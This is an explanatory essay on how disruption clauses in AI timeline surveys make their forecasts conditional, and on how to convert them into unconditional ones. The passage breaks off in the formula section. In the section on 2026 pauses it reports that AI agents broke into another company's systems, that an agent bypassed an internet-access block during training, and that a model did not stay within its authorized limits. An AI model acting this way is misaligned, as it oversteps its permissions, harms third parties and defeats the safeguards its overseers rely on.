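# Disruption clauses in AI timeline questions, and how to turn conditional forecasts into unconditional ones

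## What a conditional AI timeline forecast says

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, most often the ability to do everything human workers can do. Forecasters extrapolate trends in AI progress, follow prediction markets or ask experts. The longest-running survey of this kind is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research project AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 among researchers who publish at leading AI venues.

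Many AI timeline surveys include a disruption clause, an instruction to assume that no catastrophe or other major setback interrupts scientific progress. The answers are conditional forecasts, which are probabilities or dates given on the assumption that some condition holds, in this case that no disruption occurs. An unconditional forecast accounts for every possible course of events, including disruption.

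The best-known conditional forecast comes from the 2023 ESPAI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports answers collected from 2,778 researchers in October 2023. The respondents put the chance of machines outperforming humans at every task at 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047, "if science continues undisrupted". These estimates assume that nothing seriously disrupts science, and the survey team did not ask, as part of that question, how likely the assumption is to hold. The 50% figure is therefore not an estimate of how likely such machines are to exist by 2047, all things considered.

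### The event in question

The event is called high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which the survey defines as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A system that matched people at every task but cost more than their wages would not qualify, nor would one that beat them at all but a few tasks. The definition excludes aspects of tasks "for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous", such as being acceptable as a jury member.

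The definition ends with the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". HLMI therefore arrives when machines could do the work, even if employers haven't bought them or the law doesn't allow them. The 2047 date refers to this technical capability, and machines might not replace workers on a large scale until much later.

The instruction to consider feasibility rather than adoption is part of the definition of HLMI, so HLMI is no later if hospitals are slow to install the machines. The disruption clause is a condition on the world in which HLMI does or does not appear. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asks respondents to "assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". A war that closed the laboratories would delay HLMI, but under the clause, respondents should leave such a war out of their forecasts.

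### From three answers per person to one curve

The year 2047 is calculated from survey answers. AI Impacts put the HLMI question to 1,714 randomly selected respondents, each of whom gave three pairs of a year and a probability in one of two formats.

Half of the respondents were asked how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Their median answers were 5, 20 and 50 years, according to Adamczewski (2024), *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis on AI Impacts' website. The other half were asked how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 and 40 years, and their median answers were 10%, 30% and 50%.

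The two formats should logically lead to the same dates, but they do not. When Grace and colleagues analysed the halves separately, the fixed-probabilities answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years, while the fixed-years answers gave a 50% chance after 34 years. In the January 2024 preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) wrote that they did not know which format was more accurate, and they gave both equal weight.

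The analysts fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three answers to get a full curve. Gamma distributions are a family of smooth curves that rise from zero towards 100%, with two adjustable parameters that set how soon and how steeply they rise. Two parameters can match two points exactly but usually not three, so a fitted curve often misses at least one of the person's answers. Adamczewski checked how much this mattered by substituting curves that pass through all three points. Some of the individual gamma fits were very poor, but the substitution hardly changed the overall result.

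In the last step, the analysts averaged the probabilities from all the individual curves for each calendar year. If a survey had only two respondents, and their curves gave 80% and 20% for 2047, the mean would be 50%, although neither person thinks the odds are even. So a 50% chance by 2047 doesn't mean that half of AI researchers expect HLMI by 2047. Answers in the real survey varied widely, and on the 40-year question the middle 70% ran from 10% to 95%. Averaging the years instead of the probabilities would not have worked, because some people entered enormous numbers. The mean answer for the 90% date was about 457,000 years, while the median was 50.

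The forecast is an arrival curve, which gives the probability that HLMI has arrived by each date (a cumulative distribution function). The 2023 curve passes through 10% in 2027, 20% in 2031, 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110. It rises more slowly over time, taking 16 years to go from 20% to 50% and 63 years to go from 50% to 80%. The 50% date alone doesn't show this, which is why Adamczewski recommends giving two points on the curve. His preferred summary pools the HLMI answers with answers to a similar question about occupations, and it reaches 50% in 2073. Only the HLMI question includes the disruption clause, so his pooled date is only partly conditional.

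### The newer figure

AI Impacts collected answers for its 2024 survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, by AI Impacts, announces the results with the words "sooner than we thought". *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that the researchers put a 50% chance on HLMI by 2042, five years earlier than in the 2023 survey. The date was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey. (Portfolio gives 2059 for 2022, the figure AI Impacts first published, before small changes to its code and data cleaning.)

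Portfolio explains the definition of HLMI without mentioning the condition, but the condition very probably still applies. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that her team has used almost identical questions every year.

The survey answers behind the 2042 date were already more than 18 months old on publication, and researchers would probably give earlier dates now. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the past 18 months of progress and judged that AI experts had underestimated it, though by less than superforecasters, people with strong records in geopolitical prediction. AI Impacts also thinks its survey sample includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues it draws invitations from. These points concern how fast AI is moving and don't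 affect the disruption clause, which would apply equally to a new survey.

### What the condition does to the number

A conditional probability is the chance of one thing given another. Write A for "HLMI exists by 2047" and N for "no major disruption happens before 2047". Then

P(A | N) = P(A and N) / P(N)

where the left-hand side reads "the probability of A given N". The division by P(N) confines the calculation to the cases in which N is true.

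Suppose there are 100 equally likely futures, and in 10 of them a major disruption sets science back before 2047. (The 10 is only for illustration; the real chance of disruption might be lower or much higher.) The survey's 50% applies to the 90 undisrupted futures, so HLMI exists by 2047 in 45 of them. The forecast contains no information about the 10 disrupted futures.

The unconditional probability counts all 100 futures, so it depends on how many of the 10 disrupted ones have HLMI by 2047, either because it came before the disruption or because science recovered in time. If none do, HLMI exists by 2047 in 45 of the 100 futures. If all do, it exists in 55. A disruption presumably makes HLMI less likely by any given date, which narrows the range to between 45 and 50, with the published figure at the top. A reader who mistakes the conditional figure for an unconditional one will therefore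 tend to think HLMI is nearer than it is.

HLMI may never arrive in some futures. A catastrophe could permanently end advanced research, or HLMI could prove impossible to build even in a peaceful world. An unconditional arrival curve therefore need not reach 100%. If science never recovers in 4 of the 10 disrupted futures, and HLMI had not arrived before the disruption in those 4, the curve can never pass 96%. The average arrival date is then undefined, because some futures have no date to average. The 50% date is still defined as long as the curve reaches 50%.

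The ESPAI method cannot represent the possibility that HLMI is never feasible. Every gamma curve approaches 100% over time, so the mean of the curves does too. A respondent who saw a 20% chance that HLMI would never be feasible, even without any disruption, could not honestly enter any year for the 90% point. Some of the enormous numbers in the data may come from such respondents, although nobody can tell from the answers alone.

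### Planning with the date

People who quote the figure tend to leave out the condition. VentureBeat wrote that those polled "predicted a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047". A headline in the payments-industry outlet PYMNTS, *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*, also leaves it out. The career-advice organization 80,000 Hours gives "50% by 2047" in its review of expert forecasts, *Shrinking AGI timelines*.

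How much harm this does depends on the decision. A regulator who wants to know how long she has to prepare safety rules if AI research goes on as usual needs the conditional date. So does a government planner who already keeps a separate scenario for a major war or pandemic and wants a date for the scenario without one. If he used an unconditional date there, he would count the disaster twice.

A student choosing a profession, or a pension fund deciding what to hold for thirty years, needs the overall chance that HLMI exists by the 2040s, whatever else happens. For them, 50% by 2047 is too high, though by at most five points in the example with 10 disrupted futures. Because the arrival curve flattens after 2047, a five-point drop would delay the 50% date by several years. If 30 futures out of 100 were disrupted, the chance of HLMI by 2047 could be as low as 35%.

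The clause can also make forecasters appear to disagree when they don't. The price in a prediction market on the same event, but without a disruption clause, also reflects the chance of a disruption. It could be several points below the ESPAI figure even if traders and researchers held the same view of AI.

The condition is probably not the largest source of error in the 2047 date, since the choice between two formats of the same question moved it by 17 years. Nobody knows which format is closer to the truth, so readers cannot correct for that choice. The condition shifts the date in a known direction, though, and readers can work out roughly how far by estimating the chance of a disruption and what would follow it. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace wants readers to treat the forecasts as "rough estimates", but she also argues that policymakers cannot avoid relying on such guesses, since any decision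 to rush or regulate a technology is already a bet on how it will turn out.

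## How the clause has been worded since 2011

The ESPAI's disruption clause appears word for word in an earlier survey, from 2012 and 2013. A 2011 poll used a narrower clause, and some later surveys had none. Reviews of expert forecasts tend to list the results of all these surveys together, although the respondents were not making the same assumption.

### The 2011 poll

For *Machine Intelligence Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) polled participants at a conference on machine intelligence that Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute held in January 2011. They collected 35 anonymous paper forms, a response rate of about 41%. The timing question began "Assuming no global catastrophe halts progress" and asked for the years by which participants saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence, meaning a machine that could "substitute for humans in virtually all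 cognitive tasks".

Under this wording, respondents should leave an event out of their forecasts only if it is a global catastrophe and halts progress. A pandemic that slowed research for ten years without stopping it would not qualify, so a respondent who expected one should have given later dates. A treaty that banned AI research everywhere would not qualify either, because few people would call a treaty a global catastrophe. For the same reason, respondents should include a pause by AI developers in their forecasts.

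The form also invited participants to "Feel free to answer 'never'". Someone who expected a nuclear war to end research before anyone built such a machine had no reason to give that answer, because the clause excluded that possibility. "Never" suited people who thought the machine impossible, as two of the 35 apparently did, or who expected something other than a catastrophe, such as a permanent ban, to prevent it.

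The median answers were 2028 for a 10% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2150 for 90%. Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results "with a large grain of salt" because there were few participants, and they had chosen to attend a conference on the subject.

### A wider clause

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) sent an online questionnaire to about 550 people between November 2012 and May 2013. The recipients were participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI and two conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. Of these, 170 people answered, 72 of them from the AGI conferences.

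In the timing question, respondents had to "assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The sentence opened with "For the purposes of this question", so the assumption applied only to that question.

This clause excludes more scenarios than the 2011 one did. The disruption can have any cause, and it need not be global or stop research entirely. A war between a few countries that closed many of the world's leading laboratories would qualify, even if scientists elsewhere carried on. The clause excludes only "major" disruptions, so the forecast still includes small setbacks. It is less clear whether the clause applies to regulation. A moratorium on AI research would interrupt only one field, and its supporters would not call it negative.

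Müller and Bostrom called the 2011 question "quite similar" to theirs, and they had tried to make their answers comparable with earlier polls. The median date for a 50% chance moved from 2050 in the first survey to 2040 in the second, and the date for a 90% chance moved from 2150 to 2075. Several things could have produced the shift. The wider clause should bring dates forward, because it excludes more bad futures. The definition of HLMI also became easier to meet, requiring a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human" instead of virtually all cognitive tasks. The respondents also differed, and those from the AGI conferences, the largest group, gave the earliest median for a 50% chance. The two surveys therefore can't show whether experts had become more optimistic about AI.

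The "never" option was more elaborate than in 2011. For each of the three probabilities, respondents either picked a year between 2012 and 5000 from a menu or ticked a box marked "never". Someone who thought that HLMI would probably arrive at some point, but that the chance of it ever arriving was below 90% even without major disruptions, could therefore choose, for example, 2060 for the 50% chance and "never" for the 90% chance. Respondents cannot express that view this way in the ESPAI questions.

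Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their averages. This hardly matters for the 50% date, where only seven people answered "never", but about one in six did for the 90% date. If the median for that date also omits them, 2075 is the middle answer among the roughly 142 people who named a year. Counting "never" as later than any year would then move the median of all 170 answers to about the 60th percentile of the years people named, and so to a later date.

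The survey's abstract mentions neither the clause nor the omitted answers. It gives a 50% chance of HLMI around 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. More than a decade later, *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) repeats the 2040–2050 date without a condition. It cites Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which used material from the survey.

Müller and Bostrom used a different condition in their later questions. They told respondents to assume that HLMI "will at some point exist" and asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass humans in most professions within 30 years. The median answer was 75%. The ESPAI includes a similar question with a similar assumption, and its median answer in 2023 was 60%.

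Unlike a disruption clause, an assumption that HLMI will exist removes every future without HLMI, including those in which it turns out to be impossible. It keeps futures in which a disaster delays HLMI by a century. A reader who adds 30 years to 2040 to get a date for machines far beyond human ability relies on both the disruption clause and the assumption that HLMI will exist.

### The ESPAI questions

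The ESPAI's HLMI question includes Müller and Bostrom's sentence word for word. The 2016 survey's wording is available in *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), which asked some of the 2016 respondents the same question again in 2019. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) quotes the clause in its summary of results, directly after the 50% date, and notes that the estimates are conditional on it. The 2023 survey also includes the clause, and the 2024 survey very probably does.

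In the abstract of the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues shortened the clause to "If science continues undisrupted". This omits the words "major" and "negative", so read literally, it would exclude even a brief funding crisis in one country. The respondents answered the longer version, so that version determines what their date covers.

The clause does not cover the survey's question about the full automation of labor (FAOL), because it applies to only one question. AI Impacts defines FAOL as the point at which machines could do every occupation's work better and more cheaply than people. In 2023, 774 answers gave a 50% chance of FAOL by 2116, 69 years after the HLMI date. Portfolio gives 2098 for the 2024 survey, 56 years after the HLMI date, and reports that the survey team does not know why the two dates are so far apart.

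The missing clause could account for some of the gap, because respondents to the FAOL question were free to include wars and other disasters, but it probably doesn't account for much. The 2023 HLMI curve is a little above 80% in 2116. Suppose that FAOL and HLMI were the same event, and that the two groups of respondents had the same views and only the clause differed. To bring 80% down to the FAOL figure of 50%, the FAOL group would have to see a nearly 40% chance of a disruption that prevented HLMI until at least 2116. Some researchers may be that pessimistic, but it is hard to believe they are typical. The definitions and the way the survey team introduced the questions must explain a good part of the difference.

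Other phrases in the survey exclude some kinds of restraint from the forecast. For example, "Think feasibility, not adoption" excludes legal and commercial limits on using capable machines. The phrase is less helpful if a law or a voluntary pause stops researchers from developing the machines. The definition of HLMI requires machines that "can" do every task, so it isn't met until someone develops them. The answer then depends on whether the law or pause counts as a major negative disruption, a term the survey does not define.

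The survey's questions about 39 narrower tasks, such as writing a popular song, are more explicit. AI Impacts counts a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year, and adds "Ignore the question of whether they would choose to." So a laboratory that knows how to build a system but holds back for safety reasons doesn't delay the date, though a pause that began several years earlier, before the laboratory knew how, would.

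The HLMI question does not offer "never" as an answer. In the fixed-years format, a person who thinks HLMI impossible can enter 0% for all three years, but the fixed-probabilities format requires a number of years. The analysts then fit gamma curves to the answers from both formats, and these curves assume that HLMI will eventually arrive. Zhang and colleagues, who used the same kind of curve, acknowledged that respondents might believe HLMI would never arrive and warned readers to keep this in mind for dates far in the future.

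### Surveys without a clause

Zhang and colleagues surveyed two groups in 2019. The main group was researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2018, and 289 of them gave usable answers to the HLMI question. Their version had no disruption clause. It defined HLMI as the point when machines could collectively perform more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. It excluded tasks that law or custom reserves for humans, such as jury service, but did not mention war, catastrophe or limits on AI research. Respondents who expected any of these to delay HLMI should have included the delay in their forecasts.

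The second group was 49 people who had also answered the 2016 ESPAI. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers gave them the 2016 definition and clause. Their date for a 50% chance moved from 2062 to 2076, although a change of that size could be random variation in so small a group.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the main group with all the 2016 respondents. The date for a 50% chance was 2060 in 2019 and 2058 in 2016. AI Impacts' figure for 2016 is 2061 because the two teams combined the individual curves differently. Zhang and colleagues took the similar dates as a sign that expert opinion had been stable.

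But the questions had changed in two ways. The new definition was easier to satisfy, which should make dates earlier, and the clause was gone, which should make them later if respondents think about disruptions at all. The two effects may have cancelled out, or one of them may have hidden a real change of opinion. AI Impacts likewise judged in 2022 that much of the 2019 data was not directly comparable with its own because of the rewording. The 49 returning respondents are the better guide to how views changed, since the same people answered the same question both times.

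Of the two 2019 groups, the one with the clause gave a date 16 years later than the one without it. A disruption clause should make the date earlier, so the gap more likely comes from the stricter definition that went with the clause, under which machines must do every task more cheaply as well as better. Comparing the two groups therefore doesn't measure the effect of the clause.

Zhang and colleagues also changed the questions about narrower tasks. They asked when AI systems would achieve each one and when the result would be "made public", whereas the ESPAI asked only when each would be feasible. If a laboratory kept a result secret or decided not to build the system, the date would change in the 2019 survey but not in the ESPAI.

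Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) report no disruption clause in *Forecasting Transformative AI*. They surveyed people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018 and received 164 complete responses. Respondents estimated how many years it would take before AI systems could do 50%, 90% or 99% of the tasks that people are paid to do, at the level of a typical human. The paper describes most of the instructions without reprinting them, so the questionnaire might have contained a clause that the paper leaves out. As reported, the forecasts are unconditional. The median estimate was 50 years for a 50% chance that AI systems could do 99% of these tasks.

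Respondents could type in any number of years, and there was no "never" box. Gruetzemacher and colleagues treated any answer above 5,000 years as "never", a limit they took from the end of Müller and Bostrom's menu. Some respondents confirmed in the comment box that they had used an extreme number to mean "never". For the others, this is a reasonable interpretation.

### Dates that assume nobody slows down

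Catastrophes and wars can interrupt AI research, but governments and companies can also slow it on purpose, and none of the survey wordings clearly excludes deliberate slowdowns. A forecaster can exclude them by asking how soon AI would arrive if developers went as fast as is technically feasible. This condition rules out disasters, regulation and voluntary pauses, so it should give the earliest date of any of the wordings.

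A 2026 scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, shows how large the difference could be. In it, the United States and China delay the creation of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, until 2040. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario and also wrote *AI 2027*, says superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 "if not for decisive action on the part of the US and Chinese governments". The 2030 date is therefore conditional on the two governments not stepping in. The group calls the scenario a recommendation and not a prediction, so 2040 is not its forecast, and the ten-year gap does not measure how much delay it expects.

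It is unclear which of the two dates matches the ESPAI clause. A respondent who considers a government-imposed delay a major negative disruption to science would ignore it and answer as if development went ahead at full speed. Another might think that science was continuing normally under new rules and include the delay in their estimate. The two could agree about the technology and the chance of government action and still give dates years apart.

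Forecasting sites also attach conditions to dates. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* refers readers to a question titled "Conditional date of Artificial General Intelligence" on Metaculus, a site where members of the public post forecasts. The title does not name the condition, which may have nothing to do with disasters. Metaculus puts a question's terms in the text below its title, so readers need to check that text against the survey's clause before comparing a Metaculus date with an ESPAI date.

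### The wordings compared

The four middle columns of the table show whether respondents should leave each kind of event out of their forecasts. "Unclear" means reasonable respondents could read the wording either way.

| Source | Year asked | Condition | Catastrophe | War | Regulation | Voluntary pauses | Could respondents answer "never"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 2011 | "Assuming no global catastrophe halts progress" | Left out if it halts progress | Left out only if it is a global catastrophe and halts progress | Included | Included | Yes |
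| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | "assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption" | Left out | Left out if it seriously disrupts science | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, for each probability |
| AI Impacts, HLMI question | 2016, 2022, 2023 and very probably 2024 | Same as Müller and Bostrom | Left out | Left out if it seriously disrupts science | Limits on use left out; limits on research unclear | Pauses in use left out; pauses in research unclear | No box; 0% possible in the fixed-years format |
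| AI Impacts, FAOL question | 2023 | None | Included | Included | Limits on research included | Pauses in research included | No box; 0% possible in the fixed-years format |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 2018 | None reported | Included | Included | Included | Included | No box; answers above 5,000 years counted as "never" |
| Zhang and colleagues, main group | 2019 | None | Included | Included | Included, except laws that reserve tasks for humans | Included | No box; 0% possible in the fixed-years format |
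| Zhang and colleagues, returning respondents | 2019 | Same as the ESPAI HLMI question | Left out | Left out if it seriously disrupts science | Limits on use left out; limits on research unclear | Pauses in use left out; pauses in research unclear | No box; 0% possible in the fixed-years format |
| AI Futures Project, 2030 date | 2026 | "if not for decisive action on the part of the US and Chinese governments" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Left out for these two governments | Not mentioned | Not a survey |

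## What counts as a major negative disruption

Respondents to the ESPAI have to decide for themselves what a major negative disruption is. The 2022 AI Impacts questionnaire states the disruption clause in one sentence, with no definition or examples, though its question on AI safety research includes both. AI Impacts' page on the 2023 survey defines HLMI and FAOL but not disruption.

The team had ways to notice confusion. The 2022 questionnaire includes an optional box for comments "on your interpretation of this question", and Grace writes in the AI Impacts FAQ that test respondents said aloud what they thought the questions meant. If any of them found the clause confusing, the team still kept it, probably because new wording would have made the surveys harder to compare.

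Müller and Bostrom, who wrote the sentence, wanted short questions because they thought long explanations would put people off. One expert replied that they could not say what a "typical human" is. Müller and Bostrom later wished they had defined "most" professions, but they do not discuss the word "disruption".

### The words of the clause

"Human scientific activity" could mean all research or only the research that leads to HLMI, which matters when a setback hits a single field. It is also unclear how much of the work behind AI is "scientific", since companies do a lot of it and it depends on engineering and chip manufacturing. "Human" probably means "humanity's", but read literally it would exclude research done by AI. The same questionnaire asks respondents to consider a future in which "AI systems do nearly all research and development". If that happened before HLMI, an event that shut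 down the AI systems but left human scientists able to work would not, on the literal reading, interrupt human scientific activity.

Scientific activity also differs from progress, the word used in Sandberg and Bostrom's 2011 question. If thousands of researchers worked for ten years without making any progress toward HLMI, scientific activity would still have continued.

"Continues" could mean that research stays at its present level or keeps growing as it has in the past. A respondent who assumes constant budgets should give later dates than one who assumes growing budgets, and only the second would count a spending freeze as a disruption.

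"Major" could be measured in deaths, money or years of lost research, and how much a delay matters depends on the date being forecast. A two-year interruption would be a large part of the 5 years that the median respondent in 2023 gave for a 10% chance of HLMI, but a small part of the 50 years for a 90% chance, yet the same clause covers both answers.

"Negative" could mean bad for science or bad for people. For example, a government that stops dangerous research reduces scientific activity but may make the world safer. The word does make clear that respondents should not exclude a breakthrough that suddenly speeds science up.

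### Six hard cases

The COVID-19 pandemic probably falls short of a major negative disruption to science, though it has a fair claim to be one. Walsh told the science committee of the US House of Representatives that typically only research considered essential continued on campus. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed scientists in 2020 and found harm to their funding, job security, research time and use of facilities. But scientists reported less intensive work in only 15% of responses, and more intensive work in about 20%. Walsh also described researchers publishing thousands of papers at unusual speed. AI researchers, who mostly need computers, could work from home more easily than biologists. Respondents should therefore include the risk of a similar pandemic in their forecasts.

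A war that cut off the supply of advanced chips would hurt AI much more. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, consider a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where TSMC made all of the most advanced AI chips at the time. TSMC's chairman had said that an invasion would leave its factories "not operable", because they depend on constant contact with foreign suppliers. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect that moving production elsewhere would take years, even if the invasion were bloodless and other countries responded only with sanctions. Researchers also seem to think computing is this important. When Grace and colleagues asked how far AI would have got if one of five inputs had grown more slowly over the past decade, respondents thought a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have slowed AI the most.

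A war that cut off the supply of new chips seems to count as a major negative disruption, because many scientific fields need computing and few people would hesitate to call such a war a major negative event. One could object that chip manufacturing is an industry and that scientists could keep working with the chips they had, but that reading seems too literal. An embargo without fighting is harder to classify, although it could delay HLMI just as long.

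The Great Depression looks like a major disruption. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note that US patent applications fell by more than 40% during it and did not regain their earlier peak until the 1960s, though they also point out that people invented many things in the 1930s. Ordinary recessions are part of any 40-year forecast, so respondents should include them. But even a mild recession can do lasting damage to one field. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders suggest that the short recession of 1969 may have delayed interplanetary space travel by decades, because it affected what Congress was willing to spend after Apollo.

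A funding collapse confined to AI would delay HLMI more than a recession that cut every science budget slightly, so a respondent who takes the clause to be about the research that matters for the question would exclude futures with such a collapse. However, science as a whole would continue, and some of the money and people would move to other fields. The collapse may also happen because AI has stopped improving, and excluding that future would remove one of the main ways in which HLMI could turn out to be far away. Respondents should therefore include a funding collapse in their forecasts, at least when disappointing results cause it.

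A treaty that banned large training runs, the computations that produce the most capable AI models, could block the main route to HLMI for decades. That is a good reason to call it major, and it is negative if "negative" refers to the amount of research. But Allyn-Feuer and Sanders separate deliberate slowing from "derailment" by war, pandemic or depression, and they compare restraint on AI with countries' restraint on human cloning and embryo gene editing. Hardly anyone describes the limits on cloning as a disruption of science. By the same standard, respondents should include the chance of such a treaty in their forecasts, and those who think it likely should give later dates.

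An AI system that fell short of HLMI could still cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. A LessWrong commenter on AI Impacts' post about the 2023 results wrote that AI could kill everyone before anyone observed HLMI. If such a catastrophe stopped research, it would be a major negative disruption, and respondents should exclude it from their forecasts. The word "disruption" suggests something from outside AI progress, but the clause isn't limited to outside causes. The published dates therefore leave out some of the futures that people worried about AI care about most.

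One test that fits these judgments is whether an event forces a large part of science to stop or shrink. A chip war, a deep depression and a severe AI catastrophe would all do so. The funding collapse and the treaty would mainly affect one field, through decisions people made about that field. The questionnaire doesn't include this test, and a respondent who thinks only about AI research could reasonably reject it.

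### The pauses of 2026

Several decisions at AI companies in 2026 show how the clause works in practice. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). According to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, stayed on hold until 28 August.

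A wider pause followed in September, after an agent in a training run got around a block on internet access. OpenAI planned to stop "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Inference with tool-use means running a model that can operate other software. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026).

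A two-week pause at one company is not a major disruption, and a forecast that covers decades should allow for many such pauses. The September pause is more serious because it has no end date, but it applies to a single developer, whose researchers can keep working on safeguards. Respondents should allow for it in their forecasts too, unless it spreads to most of the leading companies and lasts for years.

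OpenAI also shelved the public release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) says the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorized to do. The disruption clause is irrelevant here, because HLMI arrives when a capable enough system exists, whether or not its developer releases it.

A proposed slowdown is the hardest of these events to classify. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for a slowdown that would provide "an extra year or two". He wants AI companies to coordinate the pace of progress, and countries to cooperate as a further step.

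A respondent could call this a major disruption because it would deliberately slow research toward HLMI at all the leading companies at once. A two-year delay could have a large effect on the early part of the forecast, since the 2023 survey's date for a 10% chance of HLMI was only four years away. The delay would be small compared with the 24 years to the 50% date.

But scientific activity would continue under Amodei's plan. Its supporters see the extra time as a benefit, and other sciences would not be affected. A respondent told to assume no major negative disruption should therefore still allow for the slowdown. Someone answering in October 2026 should take OpenAI's pauses as given and assign a coordinated slowdown whatever probability seems right.

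### Until when must science continue?

The clause does not specify how long science must continue without disruption. For the chance that HLMI exists by 2047, the condition could be that no major disruption happens before 2047, that none happens before HLMI arrives, or that none ever happens. The table shows which futures remain under each reading.

| Future | None before 2047 | None before HLMI arrives | None ever |
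|---|---|---|---|
| War in 2035, HLMI in 2044 | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| HLMI in 2040, war in 2045 | Excluded | Kept | Excluded |
| HLMI in 2040, war in 2060 | Kept | Kept | Excluded |
| War in 2055, HLMI in 2070 | Kept | Excluded | Excluded |

If wars and other disasters were unrelated to AI, reading the clause as "none before 2047" or as "none ever" would lead to the same forecast, since knowing whether a war breaks out in 2060 would not help predict whether HLMI existed by 2047. Reading it as "none before HLMI arrives" would lead to a higher chance of HLMI by 2047. A later arrival leaves more time for a disruption to come first, so this reading excludes a larger share of the futures in which HLMI is late.

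Taken literally, "continues" has no end date, which favours the "none ever" reading. But HLMI could by definition do a scientist's work better and more cheaply than the scientist, so human scientific activity might shrink drastically once employers adopted it. If that counts as a negative disruption, the "none ever" reading excludes many of the futures in which HLMI arrives.

"None before HLMI arrives" fits the apparent purpose of the clause, which is to find out how fast research would reach HLMI if nothing stopped it. It is a strange assumption for people who doubt that HLMI is possible, because they would have to imagine science continuing undisturbed forever.

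The wording best fits the reading "no major disruption before the date asked about". In the fixed-years format, the assumption most naturally covers the 10, 20 or 40 years that the question names. In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents name the year themselves, and the assumption runs until then. A person's 40-year figure therefore assumes a longer period without a major disruption than their 10-year figure does. Converting the forecasts into unconditional ones requires a separate probability of disruption for each date.

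On this reading, someone who expects HLMI to be dangerous could consistently give it a lower probability within 40 years than within 20. They might think HLMI likely within 20 years but expect it to wreck human science soon afterwards, in which case the 40-year forecast would exclude most of the futures with an early HLMI. Grace and colleagues treated answers in which the probability fell over time as errors and removed them. Across the whole survey, 196 people gave at least one such answer. Most of these answers were surely mistakes, but given the question's wording, a few of those about HLMI could have been carefully reasoned.

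### What stays in the forecast

Under any of these readings, a respondent who believes that HLMI cannot be built should say so, even while assuming that science continues undisturbed forever. Some ESPAI respondents did, by typing "never" or "infinity" where the form asked for a number of years. Grace and colleagues replaced these answers with 100 million years and found that the exact number made no difference to the results.

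Müller and Bostrom's survey suggests that doubts of this kind were common, although the answers are inconsistent. Nearly 18% of respondents ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim" when asked which research approaches would help produce HLMI. Anyone who meant this literally should have ticked "never" for all three probabilities. But only two of the 170 respondents ticked "never" for the 10% chance, so many of the 18% probably meant something weaker.

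Respondents should also include slow progress in their forecasts, whatever its cause. New ideas might become harder to find, or chips might stop getting cheaper. In 2023, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043 at 0.4%. They multiplied the probabilities of ten steps, including cheap computing, capable robots and the avoidance of war, pandemics and depression. Assuming no war, pandemic or depression raises the result only to about 0.7%. Their technical estimates are probably much too low, given the progress since then, but the calculation shows that a person can assume no major disruption and still expect HLMI to be very far away.

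Ordinary regulation belongs in the forecast for the same reason small setbacks do. Safety tests, licences and privacy laws slow research, and scientists are used to working under such rules. The 2023 ESPAI, for example, needed approval from an ethics committee at the University of Bonn. Respondents who expect more such rules should give later dates. However, the clause does not define when a strict licensing system becomes a ban.

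## Combining an arrival forecast with a probability of disruption

To turn a conditional forecast into an unconditional one, readers have to estimate two more numbers themselves: the chance that a major disruption happens by the date in question, and the chance that HLMI exists by then even if a disruption happens.

### The general formula

With 2047 as the date, the calculation uses four quantities:

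- F, the unconditional chance that HLMI exists by 2047
- G, the chance that HLMI exists by 2047 if no major disruption happens before then
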